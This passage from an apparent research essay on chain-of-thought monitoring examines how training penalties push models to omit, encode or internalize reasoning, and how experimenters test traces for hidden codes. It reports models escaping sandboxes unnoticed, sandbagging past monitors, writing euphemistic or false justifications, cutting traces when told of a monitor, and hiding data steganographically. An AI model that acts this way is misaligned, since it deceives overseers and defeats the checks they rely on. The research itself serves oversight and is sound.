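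How much damage a model could do with silent reasoning depends on how much planning the damage takes. One commenter on the Astra estimates argued that even four minutes of human-equivalent thought is enough for a model to wonder about escaping and choose a harmless-looking way to explore the idea, and that it could do this repeatedly during a long task. Another thought that 15 to 60 minutes was too little for long-term planning or evading good monitors, provided the measurements were accurate and the model wasn't deliberately underperforming on them.

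The serial argument limits the first commenter's point about repetition, because many short stretches of silent reasoning don't add up to one long chain unless the model carries results between them in tokens. But an agent also writes many tokens outside its reasoning trace, including commands and files, so a monitor would have to check those too.

In an experiment in AISI's report, models tried to break out of a sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技. That figure excludes the 64 percent of all test episodes in which the model refused. If it refused equally often in every sandbox,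 it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of episodes in the weakest one. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complex actions. Because the monitor never read the reasoning, the experiment doesn't show whether the models planned their escapes in writing. It suggests that simple escapes, which need the least planning, are the easiest to miss.

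## Which route penalties favour

If two ways of cheating work equally well and neither is flagged, a penalty on flagged traces favours neither. Which one a model learns probably depends on four other factors: whether the misbehaviour needs written steps, how easily the model finds each route by chance during training, how much control it has over its trace, and what the monitor flags.

Below, omission means that the model leaves out a step it can already do in a single pass. Internalization means that the model learns to use its activations to do a longer stretch of work that it used to write out.

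| Factor | Omission | Code | Internalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning it can hide | A short step | In principle, a plan of any length | As much as the network's depth allows for that kind of problem |
| How training finds it | Models already leave steps out | A swapped word is easy to find, an arbitrary code much harder | Traces can shrink a little at a time |
| Control over the trace it needs | Little | A lot, because each coded value has to be right | Little |
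| What could flag it in the text | A check for missing explanations | A check for strange or decodable wording | Only a check for suspiciously short traces |

These factors suggest the hypothesis that penalties lead to omission or vague wording when the reasoning fits within the network's depth, and to codes only when it does not.

### An example with invented numbers

With a penalty of 0.9, the earlier reward formula gives 0.1 for open cheating and 0.2 for honest work. Suppose that leaving the plan out of the trace always works for a short cheat, such as copying an expected answer, but works only 5 percent of the time for a long cheat that takes many dependent steps. Encoding the plan works 90 percent of the time for either cheat, and the monitor detects neither omitted plans nor encoded ones.

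| Way of cheating | Attempts per 100,000 | Reward, short cheat | Reward, long cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan left out | 1,000 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Plan in code | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

For the short cheat, leaving the plan out and encoding it both earn more reward than honest work, by a similar margin, but the model leaves the plan out a thousand times as often as it encodes it. Training therefore reinforces omission about a thousand times as much.

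For the long cheat, only cheating in code earns more reward than honest work. But a training run of 10,000 attempts has only about a one in ten chance of including a coded cheat. If it includes none, the penalty works and the model learns to be honest. A run of a million attempts would include about ten coded cheats, which training could reinforce.

So the hypothesis needs a third outcome. When a misbehaviour requires too much reasoning to carry out without writing it down, and a code for that reasoning is too hard to find, the model may stop misbehaving. How often this happens depends on the scale of training.

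### When the misbehaviour needs written steps

Emmons and colleagues tested monitors on harmful tasks made hard enough to require written reasoning. The models tended to reveal their intentions in that reasoning. They could learn to obscure them, but only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated optimization against the monitor. A training penalty provides roughly that kind of optimization, so these results are less reassuring about models trained against a monitor than about other models.

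OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar test. OpenAI gave Astra ordinary software tasks and told it to solve a mathematics problem on the side, hide the numerical answer in its code and avoid detection. The test used problems that Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve them as side tasks, but a monitor that read its trace and actions detected the extra mathematics every time. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually solved some problems when they were the main task but almost always failed them as side tasks.

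OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning of this kind. However, the monitor had an advantage because it was instructed to look for irrelevant mathematics. The test also only prompted Astra rather than training it, so it doesn't show what Astra would learn from thousands of penalized attempts.

The results were very different when the misbehaviour needed almost no reasoning. OpenAI told both models to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, a form of sandbagging, and their accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When the instructions also told them to evade detection, a monitor that read only the trace caught fewer than 11 percent of Astra's sandbagged answers but nearly all of Sol's. Telling Astra only that a monitor was reading its reasoning made little difference in this test.

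Sandbagging on a question, or getting it wrong on purpose, takes one short decision, which can easily stay in the activations. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none of the sandbagging on these questions. Reading the whole record didn't solve the problem either, because a deliberate mistake looks much like an honest one. OpenAI says it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably.

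Results from a test of sandbox escapes fell between these extremes. Astra had to do a coding task while secretly breaking out of a restricted environment and disabling a test monitor. It evaded the trace-only monitor mostly at low reasoning effort, and was more likely to mention the escape when it reasoned for longer. No attempt evaded a monitor that also had access to its actions.

Together, the tests are consistent with the idea that the length of the required reasoning affects whether a model can keep it out of the trace. They don't isolate the effect of length, because the tasks and monitors also differed. They also measure what Astra can do when told to evade a monitor, whereas the hypothesis is about what models learn from penalties.

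### How much control models have

A model needs more control over its trace to use a code than to leave something out. The March 2026 study by OpenAI and its academic partners used CoT-Control, a test suite that pairs more than 13,000 problems from existing benchmarks with instructions about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters or adding a given word to each sentence.

In OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, 13 reasoning models scored between 0.1 and 15.4 percent on controlling their chains of thought. The models usually interpreted the instruction correctly. Many wrote in their traces that they were breaking it, then continued to break it.

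Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control, though the effect levelled off. Control declined when models reasoned for longer. It also declined with reinforcement learning, falling more than tenfold as a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model was trained on mathematics.

Telling models that someone was monitoring their traces raised the scores slightly. The researchers also used automatic optimization to search for prompts that would make models more compliant. Some prompts helped on the instructions used in the search, but the gains mostly didn't carry over to new kinds of instruction. OpenAI took these results as good news but admitted that it didn't know why control was low or whether it would stay low.

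It didn't stay low for long. The Astra system card compares three models on traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, because longer traces are harder to control:

| Model | Traces that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The increase appeared on all three sets of questions and for all eight types of instruction. The UK AI Security Institute also found an increase in its own test, from 48 percent for Sol to 93 percent for Astra. These percentages aren't comparable with the March range, which covers traces of all lengths.

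Astra's control also rose during reinforcement learning. This is the opposite of the OLMo result but agrees with Pachocki and colleagues' November 2026 study. In the system card, OpenAI says it is fairly confident that significant direct grading of traces did not cause the rise in Astra, and quite confident that changes in architecture did not. It was still investigating the cause.

Models that are better at solving problems without a trace also tend to have more control over what their traces say. Two of Astra's traces help to show why. In one, Astra had to answer a question about an official's nickname without thinking about the question. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. Recalling a name takes little or no serial reasoning, so Astra didn't need the trace to find the answer and could fill it with anything.

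In the other case, Astra had to alternate capital and lowercase letters while working out a physics problem. Its trace followed the rule and contained a proper, readable calculation. This seems closer to what encoded reasoning requires, because the model controlled the form of the text while apparently using its content to solve the problem.

A rising CoT-Control score may mean that a model has learned to shape its text while reasoning through it, or just that it needs the text less, because CoT-Control counts both as successes. Only the first would make encoded reasoning much more likely, though the second would make it easier for the model to leave reasoning out of the text.

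### What Astra leaves out by default

Penalties can only reinforce what a model already does, so its behaviour before any penalty matters. Until recently, that behaviour seemed to favour monitoring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that longer traces made models easier to monitor, and that two frontier reinforcement-learning runs caused no clear loss of monitorability, which if anything improved early in training. OpenAI warned that much larger runs might have a different effect.

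Astra is harder to monitor than Sol even when nobody asks it to hide anything. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to Astra's shorter traces, which often leave out or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. Astra also produces more empty or nearly empty traces. On several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared traces of similar length.

Some of the gap came from wording. In one test, the models got a coding task that they couldn't complete without breaking a rule. Sol tended to say openly that it was bypassing the rule, while Astra often described the same workaround as ordinary code organization. OpenAI calls Astra's wording mildly euphemistic and doesn't consider it proof of deliberate concealment.

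On two other tests, Astra remained harder to monitor even with longer traces. In one, OpenAI added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in the trace seemed independent of it. The same kind of omission appeared in the thyroid experiments.

Astra also reacted to learning about a monitor. OpenAI instructed it to attack a honeypot, a planted storage server, and looked only at successful attacks. When OpenAI didn't mention monitoring, a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning trace caught every attack. When OpenAI told Astra that such a monitor was reading its reasoning, without asking it to hide anything, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some attacks at the highest reasoning effort had no trace. A monitor that could see Astra's actions still caught every attack.

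As far as OpenAI can tell, no penalty produced these habits, but a future penalty could reinforce them. A developer who began penalizing incriminating traces would start with a model that already writes empty traces and mild euphemisms, and has shown no sign of reasoning in a hidden code.

Information missing from a reasoning trace can sometimes be recovered. OpenAI found that asking a model a follow-up question, such as whether it had done something "sketchy", could make it easier to monitor. Most of the extra information appeared in the model's reasoning about the question rather than in its reply. The models in that study were older than Astra, so the method might work less well now.

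A false explanation can be worse than a missing one. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes an Anthropic experiment that rewarded models for choosing wrong answers suggested by hints. The models often invented arguments for those answers and didn't mention the hints.

The same report describes a UK AI Security Institute simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19 percent of violations when it saw only the actions and 51 percent when it also read the full trace. Exame notes that OpenAI's system card doesn't include the number of cases or an explanation, and that models from one family may share blind spots. Reading the trace helped monitors in many other tests. But if a plausible story can double a monitor's error rate, a penalty based on that monitor will reward models for writing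 one.

### Rewards that conflict with an honest trace

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a framework in 2026 for predicting, before training begins, whether a reward will make traces less transparent. It divides the reward into two parts,

$$R = R_{\text{out}}(y) + R_{\text{CoT}}(c),$$

where $y$ is the final output and $c$ the trace. The output part determines what the model has to compute, while the trace part determines what it may write. The framework then compares the two.

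| Relation | When it holds | Example of a trace reward | Predicted effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| In conflict | No high-scoring trace can describe the computation that earns the output reward | Penalizing talk of cheating while cheating still passes the tests | Worse |
| Orthogonal | At least one high-scoring trace describes that computation honestly | Rewarding text in capitals | None |
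| Aligned | Writing a high-scoring trace leads the model to compute better answers | Rewarding sound steps and penalizing flawed ones | Better |

If training penalises any mention of a plan to cheat, a model that cheats can't get the full reward and keep its chain of thought honest. Requiring the model to write in capitals doesn't create this conflict, because it can still state its plan to cheat.

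The researchers tested the framework on models that planted backdoors in code and models that tracked coin flips. As predicted, monitorability collapsed under the conflicting rewards and stayed high under the others. The conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimize, which the researchers attribute to a strong tendency towards transparent reasoning that training has to overcome. This may explain why some earlier experiments found no obfuscation when they applied pressure to traces.

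In the coin task, one of the conflicting rewards was a penalty on length, and the model responded with abbreviations that obscured what it was reasoning about. A developer could apply such a penalty to cut inference costs without thinking of it as a penalty on honesty.

The framework also implies that changing the output reward can remove a conflict. If a developer fixes the tests so that cheating no longer passes them, a penalty for talking about cheating no longer conflicts with the computation that scores best. But the penalty is dangerous while some cheats still work, and a developer can rarely be sure of having found them all.

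The framework assumes that the trace starts out transparent, which is less true of Astra than of earlier models. It also treats a penalty on outputs as part of the output reward, so it does not predict the spillover in the MATS programme's experiments.

It also doesn't predict which route the model will take. A conflict means that the model has to drop the honest trace, but it could leave a gap or substitute a euphemism, a false story or a code.

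### How well the hypothesis holds up

The table compares experiments that applied a penalty. The second column shows whether the model could do the relevant reasoning without writing it down.

| Experiment | Could it go unwritten? | What lost points | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's coding cheats (2025) | Probably | Thoughts about cheating | To hide its intent and keep cheating |
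| MATS terminal and hint tasks | Yes | Mentions of the shortcut in the output | Omissions and false statements |
| Baherwani and colleagues' two-question test | Yes | Text relevant to the second question | To write nothing and still answer correctly |
| Skaf and colleagues' coin task | Apparently not | Banned words and letters | Substitute letters, in one run of three |
| Google DeepMind's coin task | Apparently not | Long traces | Unclear abbreviations |

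The pattern fits the hypothesis. When the model did not need the text, it dropped or falsified it. The two cases that resemble a code both come from tasks where the model seems to have relied on what it wrote.

But the monitors changed along with the tasks. The first three experiments used checks that could take account of meaning, in at least some versions. The coin experiments penalized particular strings or the number of tokens, and an abbreviation gets past either penalty. A code may have appeared there because the task needed written steps, or because the check was easy to get around. None of these experiments separates the two explanations, which would require keeping the monitor and the kind of misbehaviour the same and varying only the number of dependent steps.

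There is good evidence, from several models and kinds of grader, that penalties make models omit their reasoning when it is short. The evidence that they make models encode longer reasoning comes from small models and toy problems. It is only an inference that a penalty would make a frontier model write a long, harmful plan in a code that a capable monitor couldn't read.

There is even less direct evidence that penalties lead to internalization. Gradually deleting written steps from training examples can produce it, but developers have to do that on purpose. No experiment in the table shows a penalty giving a model a new ability to do long computations in its activations. In each case where the written reasoning disappeared, the model could probably already do the task without it.

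The hypothesis also needs to specify which reasoning has to fit within the network's depth. As in the thyroid experiments, a model may need to write out its reasoning for the task but not the part that the monitor would flag. A penalty would then leave the long, unflagged part of the trace unchanged and favour omitting the rest. It should favour encoding only when the flagged part is itself too long for the model to do without writing it down.

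### Whether codes are a distraction

Developers have good reason to give codes a low priority. Nobody has found a production model reasoning in hidden codes, and in experiments this was much harder for models to learn than hiding a known message. Astra's losses in monitorability come mainly from short traces, missing evidence and soft wording, and a developer that focused on looking for codes would miss all of these.

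OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, because Astra shows no sign of steganographic reasoning, the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If this means tasks the model could complete without writing out any reasoning, the claim is too strong, because to evade a monitor, a model may need to leave out only the incriminating step.

Unlike omission and internalization, a code can hide an arbitrarily long chain of dependent steps. If the worst harms require long planning, codes could therefore matter a great deal even if they are rare. A penalty also removes the easier option of planning in plain English, which creates pressure towards codes in cases where omission fails.

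Models are also acquiring some of the necessary skills. Astra controls its trace much better than models released only months earlier do. More capacity in each pass might also make codes easier to use, though Astra barely improved on GPT-5.5 in the steganography benchmarks.

Models can also choose how to hide information without being told which method to use. In one of OpenAI's tests, Sol and the newer Astra both secretly passed on confidential sales figures as a side task. Astra usually hid the figures in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler places such as picture captions and the first letters of lines. The test involved steganographic messaging rather than reasoning. Because the newer model did worse, models' ability to use codes may improve unevenly, even while they quickly get better at evading monitors in other ways.

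On present evidence, omission and misleading wording deserve most of the attention, because they already cause monitors to miss things. The risk of codes is mainly a reason to limit penalties in training. If a developer penalizes Astra's empty traces, the model could satisfy the grader with a longer, false account. If the developer then penalizes the false accounts that the monitor recognizes, training rewards text that hides the cheating from the monitor. A more convincing lie would be enough to hide a short cheat, but hiding a long one might require a code.

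## Testing whether the answer depends on the trace

When a penalty removes some reasoning from a model's traces but the behaviour continues, an experimenter can change or remove the trace and see whether the behaviour changes too. This test often shows whether the reasoning is now encoded or internalized.

The experimenter has to measure the behaviour that the missing reasoning would explain, not just success at the task. As in the thyroid experiments, a model may need its trace to do the task but not to take the step that a monitor would flag. If a model cheats on coding tests, the experimenter should measure how often it still cheats.

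### Five ways to change a trace

The simplest test is to make the model answer immediately and compare its accuracy, or its rate of misbehaviour, with the rate when it writes a chain of thought first. A model that relies on encoded reasoning should do much worse without the trace, while one that has internalized the computation should do about as well, unless it needs the trace's token positions for extra computation.

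An experimenter can also cut the trace short at several points and ask for an answer at each. Plain reasoning and codes both build up the answer step by step, so accuracy should rise as the model keeps more of its trace. If the model worked out the answer internally at the start, accuracy should be high even after an early cut. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) turns this test into a single score. If $p_k$ is the probability of the model's answer after the first $k$ of $T$ tokens, the score is

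$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k,\, p_T),$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are. A score of zero means that cutting the trace never changed the probability of the answer.

Replacing the trace with filler of the same length removes its content but keeps the token positions, so a model that uses the trace only as room to compute should still get the right answer. Rewording the trace while keeping its meaning should mainly disrupt reasoning encoded in the wording or formatting.

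In the last test, the experimenter changes one intermediate value in the trace, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. The experimenter then measures how often the final answer changes to the one the altered value implies. If the reasoning is encoded, the experimenter must know where the trace stores its values.

| How the model reaches its answer | No trace | Trace cut short | Filler of equal length | Reworded trace | One value changed |
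|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | Worse | Worse, especially after an early cut | Worse | Little change | Answer follows the error |
| Code in the wording | Worse | Worse, especially after an early cut | Worse | Worse | Answer follows the error |
| Code in the meaning | Worse | Worse, especially after an early cut | Worse | Little change | Answer follows the error |
| Internalized, using the trace's positions | Worse | Worse if too few positions remain | Little change | Little change | Little change |
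| Internalized, needing no extra positions | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Testing whether the answer depends on the trace should give the same results when the model merely leaves a short step out of its trace as when it uses internalized computation that needs no extra positions.

### A hypothetical diagnosis

Suppose a developer penalizes any trace that states the switch's position in the keep/flip task. Three models learn to write what looks like a copy of the 24 instructions, and each still reports the final position correctly 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The numbers in this example are invented.

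| Model | Own trace | No trace | Reworded trace | Value changed at line 4 | Value changed at line 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 52% | 55% | 6% | 5% |
| B | 95% | 93% | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| C | 95% | 53% | 56% | 91% | 8% |

Model A depends on its trace, since its accuracy falls almost to chance without one. The reworded trace has the same meaning and about as many positions, so neither the meaning nor the number of positions can explain how A solved the problem. This suggests a code in the wording or formatting. Model B does almost as well without a trace, and rewording the trace hardly changes its accuracy, which suggests internalized computation.

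It helps to express each loss as a share of the model's advantage over guessing:

$$D = \frac{a_{\text{own}} - a_{\text{changed}}}{a_{\text{own}} - 0.5}.$$

Removing the trace eliminates 96 percent of A's advantage over guessing, and rewording the trace eliminates 89 percent. The same changes eliminate 4 and 2 percent of B's advantage. If each accuracy was measured on 200 problems, a result near 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 7 points, so A's scores of 52 and 55 percent would both be consistent with guessing.

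Changing a value gives more specific evidence. If A relies on full stops to record the switch's position, reversing one of them makes it get every later position backwards, and its accuracy drops to about 5 percent. If a model were only confused by an odd-looking trace, its accuracy would fall towards 50 percent.

Model C works out the first eight positions in its activations and the rest through the code. Without a trace or with a reworded one, its results look just like A's. But an error at line 4 hardly affects its answers, because C has already worked out the position at line 8. An error at line 16 reverses nearly all of them. Schulz and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the model that hardly ever followed an error in its first value. To confirm that C works out the first eight positions in its activations, the experimenter could give it lists of only eight instructions and no trace,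 which it should be able to solve. Decoding C's full stops would show how it got from line 8 to the end, but not how it worked out the first eight positions.

### Testing the tests

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, tried this approach on models whose reasoning they had deliberately altered. They fine-tuned copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on three kinds of puzzle, with 5,000 examples of each. One copy learned to reason using a codebook, another to write reasoning about an unrelated puzzle before answering, and a third to justify an answer already given in the prompt.

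They removed each model's trace, reworded it, or replaced it with an irrelevant one of equal length. If $p$ is the probability of the model's answer with its own trace and $p'$ the probability after the change, the score for removal or replacement is

$$\frac{\log p - \log p'}{-(\log p + \log p')}.$$

The rewording score has the opposite sign. Across the three puzzles, rewording the trace best identified the codebook model, supplying an irrelevant trace best identified the internalizing model, and removing the trace best identified the model that already had the answer.

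These were easy cases. The internalizing model had learned to write irrelevant traces, so the replacement test gave it the kind of text it would have written anyway. The third model's prompt contained the answer, and the removal test left it there. Liu and colleagues also found it hard to train the codebook and internalizing models without losing accuracy, and the effect of rewording sometimes faded later in training.

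The score can be misleading when a model is very confident. A fall in confidence from 95 to 50 percent gives 0.86, but a fall from 99 to 95 percent already gives 0.67. Liu and colleagues partly address this by comparing each altered model with the original. Without such a baseline, an experimenter could mistake a small loss of confidence for heavy dependence on the trace.

### How far models depend on their traces

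Models depend on their traces much more when the question is hard. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut short the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B and made the models choose an answer. On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the models could often give their final answer from the start, long before a monitor could tell from the trace what it would be. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, accuracy started low and rose as the trace went on.

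They also compared how fast the models' forced answers and the monitor's predictions improved over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the two rates was 0.505 on the recall questions and only 0.010 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.334 and 0.185. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) finds a similar split across 56 model-benchmark pairs. Late steps were often padding on tasks with simple answers, but cutting them removed useful work on tasks that took more computation.

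*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* measures how much the answer depends on the trace by inserting errors into traces that had led to correct answers. The table shows how often the model then gave a wrong answer.

| Model | School mathematics | Multiple-choice knowledge | Harder reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

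The kind of error differed between these columns, so the paper also planted numerical errors in a harder arithmetic task. Gemma followed them 64.5 percent of the time, compared with 3.9 percent in school mathematics.

The low figures for the DeepSeek model don't show that it reasons internally, because models that have learned to reason at length, as it had, often notice an error and correct it in writing. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, made seven kinds of edit to the traces of nine reasoning models, on problems that all nine could solve. The models nearly always recovered, even from a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact. They often began with "Wait" and then explained what was wrong. Two stayed above 99 percent accuracy after five wrong steps, with time to reason after each.

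An experimenter therefore has to check whether a model that recovers from an error corrects it openly or silently. This is hard to judge. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, another language model sorted the recoveries, and the share it labeled silent ranged from 4 to 89 percent depending on its instructions. Human readers agreed most with the labels from the instructions that produced the 89 percent figure.

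Even a silent recovery doesn't prove that the model did the whole computation in its activations. If only line 12 of a keep/flip trace is wrong, the model can still read the correct position from line 11 and apply the next two instructions. Changing several consecutive lines so that they agree with one another would make this shortcut harder, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* proposes such errors as a next step.

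### Changing the activations but not the words

An edited value can also affect the answer just by making the text inconsistent. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) compared text editing with activation patching, which keeps the words the same and replaces some of the model's activations at those word positions. Their models followed chains of two to six lookups between invented names and wrote down each result. For each step, the researchers worked out in advance which final answer a different result would lead to.

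When the researchers edited the written result, Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer 88.2 percent of the time. When they instead patched in activations from a run with the changed result, it did so 76.9 percent of the time, compared with 11.3 percent when they patched a random position. The gap between editing and patching was 20 points on chains of two lookups and 7 points on chains of six.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much a model depends on its written steps, especially on easy problems. But patching may understate that dependence. Even when they patched the original fact in the prompt, the answer changed as predicted only 83 percent of the time, so the limits of patching may explain some of the gap between the two methods' results.

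The result also depends on which layer is tested. In Qwen3-4B, the effect was gone by layer 20 of 36, apparently because the value had already reached later positions at earlier layers. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) reports cases where models write a plausible trace but seem to make little use of it, and warns that a low score at one layer does not always mean the model bypassed the trace.

### When the change itself causes the drop

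Removing or shortening a trace can hurt a model's performance because the model has rarely had to answer that way. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies a model that decides whether to intervene or hold back. Without reasoning, it intervened almost every time. Cutting its reasoning short also changed many decisions, but neutral filler pushed the model towards intervening too, so disrupting the usual format was enough to have this effect. After allowing for this, the paper found that the content of the reasoning had a modest influence.

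In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) recommends pairing each edit with a control that has the same amount of text but lacks the relevant content, and adding a separate condition that only gives the model more computation. Without these controls, an experimenter can't tell whether an edit affected the answer because the model lost the reasoning or because it had less computation available.

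In experiments by von Recum and colleagues, rewording the trace lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit, including planted errors. The reworded traces kept their meaning but lost many expressions of doubt. About 15 percent of sentences in ordinary traces expressed doubt, compared with 8 percent of the sentences the models wrote after rewording. Many models also stopped reasoning much sooner. A drop in accuracy after rewording can therefore mean that the model has become less careful. Before concluding that the trace contained a code, an experimenter should check whether restoring the doubts restores the accuracy.

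In their rewording test, Lanham and colleagues also varied how much of each trace's opening they reworded. If the trace is plain reasoning, a longer opening preserves more of the original argument, so the model should reach its original answer more often. Rewording more of an encoded trace would destroy more of the hidden reasoning, so agreement with the original answer should stay flat or fall. Agreement rose smoothly with the length of the opening on most of their tasks.

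A model might also behave differently because it realizes that someone has edited its trace. This seems uncommon in open models. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned four open models that their traces might have been edited. The models were generally only slightly better than chance at detecting edits, and often missed the deletion of half a trace. Without a warning, they did no better than chance. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), fewer than 1 percent of continuations from each of 14 models mentioned tampering. But a model can perform worse on unfamiliar text without recognizing it as edited. Napa and colleagues also point out that the models most likely to notice edits are proprietary, and outsiders can't edit their traces. Only the developers can run most of these tests on those models.

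### Models that can use either route

A model that scores well without a trace can do the work internally, but it may not do so when it has a trace. Suppose Model B still scored 93 percent without a trace, but fell to 30 percent when the experimenter changed a value in the trace. It would then be following the written value in about seven attempts out of ten, even though it can usually answer correctly without a trace. This would show only which source the model follows when the written value and its internal computation disagree, and it may use both when they agree.

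A model using a code that survives rewording might score 95 percent on the keep/flip task with its own trace, 52 percent without a trace and 94 percent with a reworded one. A model that reasons plainly could get the same scores. If a model clearly needs its trace but a monitor finds no reasoning about the switch there, the trace may carry a code in its meaning rather than its exact wording. The model may also need the trace for something else, such as the token positions at which it computes.

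*CRoS* (2026) reports that rewarding models for scoring well on these tests can backfire. Under two rewards based on cutting the trace short, only 27 and 30 percent of traces explicitly derived the final answer, compared with 74 percent under the paper's own method. A model can earn such a reward by writing less useful reasoning and guessing more, since a guess is likely to change wherever the trace is cut. If the reward is instead for answers that follow planted errors, a model can score higher by checking its work less.

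## Detecting and decoding a code in the trace

Changing or removing a trace can show that a model relies on a code, but not what the code records. To read the code, an investigator has to find a mapping from some feature of the text to the states of a computation. If $\phi_k$ is the feature at step $k$ and $s_k$ is the state, the investigator wants a function $g$ such that

$$g(\phi_k) = s_k$$

at nearly every step. In the switch problem, the feature is the end of each line, and $g$ turns a full stop into "on". In the code that Roger and Greenblatt taught GPT-3.5-Turbo, the feature is the opening sentence and the state is an election year. For Skaf and colleagues' coin-tracking model, the feature is a letter.

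A text has so many features that some will match the states by chance. Suppose a trace of the switch problem has six steps and each candidate feature takes one of two values at random. If either value can stand for either state, about one feature in 32 will match all six steps, so a search through 1,000 features would find about 31 false codes. The remedy is to fix the mapping and then test it on new traces, because a false code has only about a one in 17 million chance of matching 24 more steps.

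The states can be harder to guess than the features. In a toy problem, the investigator can work out the states from the question. But if a model may be planning sabotage, nobody knows what its intermediate steps would be, so the investigator may have to start from an outcome, such as whether the model cheated.

### Passages with no purpose

The simplest detector is another language model that looks for passages with no apparent purpose. The monitor in Schulz and colleagues' experiments worked this way. A developer can use this kind of detector without a theory about the code, and it is practical to run on a lot of text.

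This method assumes that hidden content looks out of place, but Anwar and colleagues point out that coded text can look entirely normal and that strange text can be a harmless by-product of training.

A model reading an encoded trace may do better if it reasons for longer. Anwar and colleagues gave two Qwen models coin-tracking traces written with the code words "Sun" and "Moon", and made the models reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" to their reasoning. The models then worked out the two meanings more often and got more use out of the traces. But a two-word code is about as easy as a code can be, and the models could also see the problem.

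### Comparison with ordinary traces

An investigator can also compare a suspected trace statistically with ordinary ones. If a model normally leaves out the full stop on 1 percent of lines, a 24-line trace with ten full stops missing would almost never occur by chance.

This requires a sample of traces that contain no code. Anwar and colleagues object that this is circular for language models, because to collect such a sample the investigator must already know which traces are coded. Traces from another model are a poor substitute, since ordinary reasoning varies a lot between models and training methods. So are traces from before reinforcement learning, because the training may have changed the model's style without teaching it a code.

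A code can also leave the statistics unchanged. Suppose a model normally uses numbered lists half the time and bulleted lists the other half. If it starts using numbered lists to signal that a switch is on and bulleted lists to signal that it is off, and the switch is on half the time, the proportions stay the same. Researchers have built schemes in which coded text has exactly the same distribution as ordinary text, so no statistic of the text alone can reveal the code. Anwar and colleagues still think statistical tests could be a quick first screen before slower methods.

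### Decoders trained on text and states

If the investigator can guess what information the code records, they can train a classifier to decode it. They pair samples of text with the information each is suspected to encode, use these pairs to train the classifier, and test it on new traces. The classifier can pick up combinations of features that nobody thought to list.

A decoder can succeed without reading the code. The encoded trace in the switch problem repeats the instructions, so a classifier that learned to count flips could predict every position without using the full stops. The investigator should train a second decoder on the same traces with the punctuation standardized. If it does just as well, the punctuation wasn't needed. Even a decoder that does rely on the punctuation shows only that the information is in the text, not that the model uses it.

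Prompting a model to decode the text is easier than training a decoder, but it can miss a simple code. In an experiment by Anwar and colleagues, a model signalled loan applicants' nationality through the tone of its summaries. Neither that model nor the base model could infer nationality from the summaries, with accuracies of 44 and 46 percent. Both could infer the loan decision with 88 percent accuracy, because a negative tone suggests a rejection. A decoder trained on summaries labelled by nationality would probably have found the connection between tone and nationality.

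That experiment reproduced only the first part of an earlier one by Farquhar and colleagues. According to Anwar and colleagues, the model in the earlier experiment also began by using tone, which any reader can interpret. After much more reinforcement learning, it switched to a private code that helped it more than it helped the base model. A developer who checked only the early stage would not have found this code.

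### How much more the model gets from its trace

Anwar and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't require the investigator to find the code. They compare how much the trace helps the model with how much it helps an outside reader of similar ability who doesn't know the code. If the trace is written in plain language, both should benefit.

Let $X$ be the problem and $Z$ the trace. $U_M(X)$ is the best average score the model can get from the problem alone, and $U_M(X, Z)$ is the best it can get with the trace as well. $U_O$ is the same for the outside reader. The benefit of the trace to each is

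$$I_M = U_M(X, Z) - U_M(X), \qquad I_O = U_O(X, Z) - U_O(X),$$

and the *steganographic gap* is

$$\Delta = I_M - I_O.$$

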